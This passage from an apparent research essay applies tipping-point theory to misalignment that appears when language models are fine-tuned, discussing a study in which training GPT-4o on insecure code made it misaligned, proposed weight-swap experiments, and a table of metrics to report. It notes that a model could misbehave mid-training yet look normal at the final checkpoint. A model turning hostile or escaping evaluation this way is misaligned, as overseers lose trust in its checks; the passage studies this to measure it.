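Fine-tuning can change a model substantially within a few dozen steps, so the assumption of slow drift may fail too. Rate-induced tipping, in which the state falls behind a moving attractor, might then describe an abrupt change better than bifurcation-induced or noise-induced tipping.

The result most suggestive of R-tipping comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its usual value eliminated 76.5% of the misalignment from training on insecure code and preserved 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. The paper presents this as a way to avoid overtraining and does not call it R-tipping.

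That label would be premature because, with the same number of steps, a lower learning rate also moves the weights less far. A developer would need about 33 times as many steps to move them a similar distance. If the misalignment then returned, the cause would be distance, not speed. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of learning-rate schedules suggests that distance is the cause, because no schedule gave clearly better alignment at an equal or lower training loss.

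The effect is also in the wrong direction for R-tipping in the training loop. There the weights are the state, and a parameter such as the data mix would have to change too fast for them to follow. A lower learning rate makes the weights slower to follow, which should make R-tipping more likely. In the generation loop, the weights are the parameter, and a lower learning rate slows their change. But when testers start every reply from a fresh prompt, there is no earlier text that could fall behind the changing weights.

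R-tipping is more plausible when a company replaces the weights during a conversation. Suppose the double-well landscape moves 1.2 units to the left in one step. A ball resting in the left valley at −1 is now to the right of the hilltop, which has moved to −1.2, so it rolls into the right valley. If the landscape instead moves in twelve steps of 0.1 and the ball has time to settle after each, it stays in the left valley.

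A tester could do the same with a long polite conversation, replacing the old weights either all at once or through ten intermediate versions. If the text turns hostile after the single replacement but stays polite when the new weights are reached gradually, R-tipping is the best explanation. The tester would have to repeat both procedures many times to rule out chance.

*Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) notes that R-tipping can occur even when the input changes more slowly than the system recovers, if the position of the stable state is very sensitive to the input. Feudel adds that R-tipping doesn't require a second stable state, since the system can make a large excursion and return. A model could therefore misbehave halfway through a fast fine-tuning run and look normal at the final checkpoint.

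High learning rates can also cause failures that are not R-tipping. Dinc and colleagues trained their one-dimensional model to wait for a set time before changing its output. A wait of 100 units requires the model's parameter r to be about 0.00025, and a wait of 1,000 requires a value one hundred times smaller. Updates that are too large can move r into a region where the slope of the loss vanishes, so training no longer corrects the error. The critical learning rate falls as the required wait grows. R-tipping depends on how fast a parameter changes, but here the learning rate stays constant during each run and the failure depends on its value.

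### When to report a number instead of a label

The label N-tipping fits when the weights are fixed and a random draw ends a regime that usually outlasts the test. B-tipping fits when a regime outlasts the test at the earlier weights, but at the later ones a continuing conversation leaves it promptly in nearly every run. Slow replacement of the weights must give the same result, or R-tipping remains possible. In other cases, a probability or a rate is more accurate:

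| Situation | What to report |
|---|---|
| Every reply starts from a fresh context | The probability of bad behaviour per reply, with the prompts and the temperature |
| Drift and sampling both contribute to lasting switches | The rates of switching and returning per turn, before and after fine-tuning |
| Prompts change at different checkpoints | The share of prompts that have changed at each checkpoint |
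| Training runs with different seeds disagree | The share of runs that changed, and the number of runs |
| The result depends on the speed of training | The misalignment rate at each learning rate, compared at equal training loss |

For the barrier that fell from 6.9 to 5.5, a developer could report that fine-tuning raised the chance of a lasting switch within 50 turns from 5% to 18%. That report would be correct whether the change in weights lowered the barrier or strengthened the noise.
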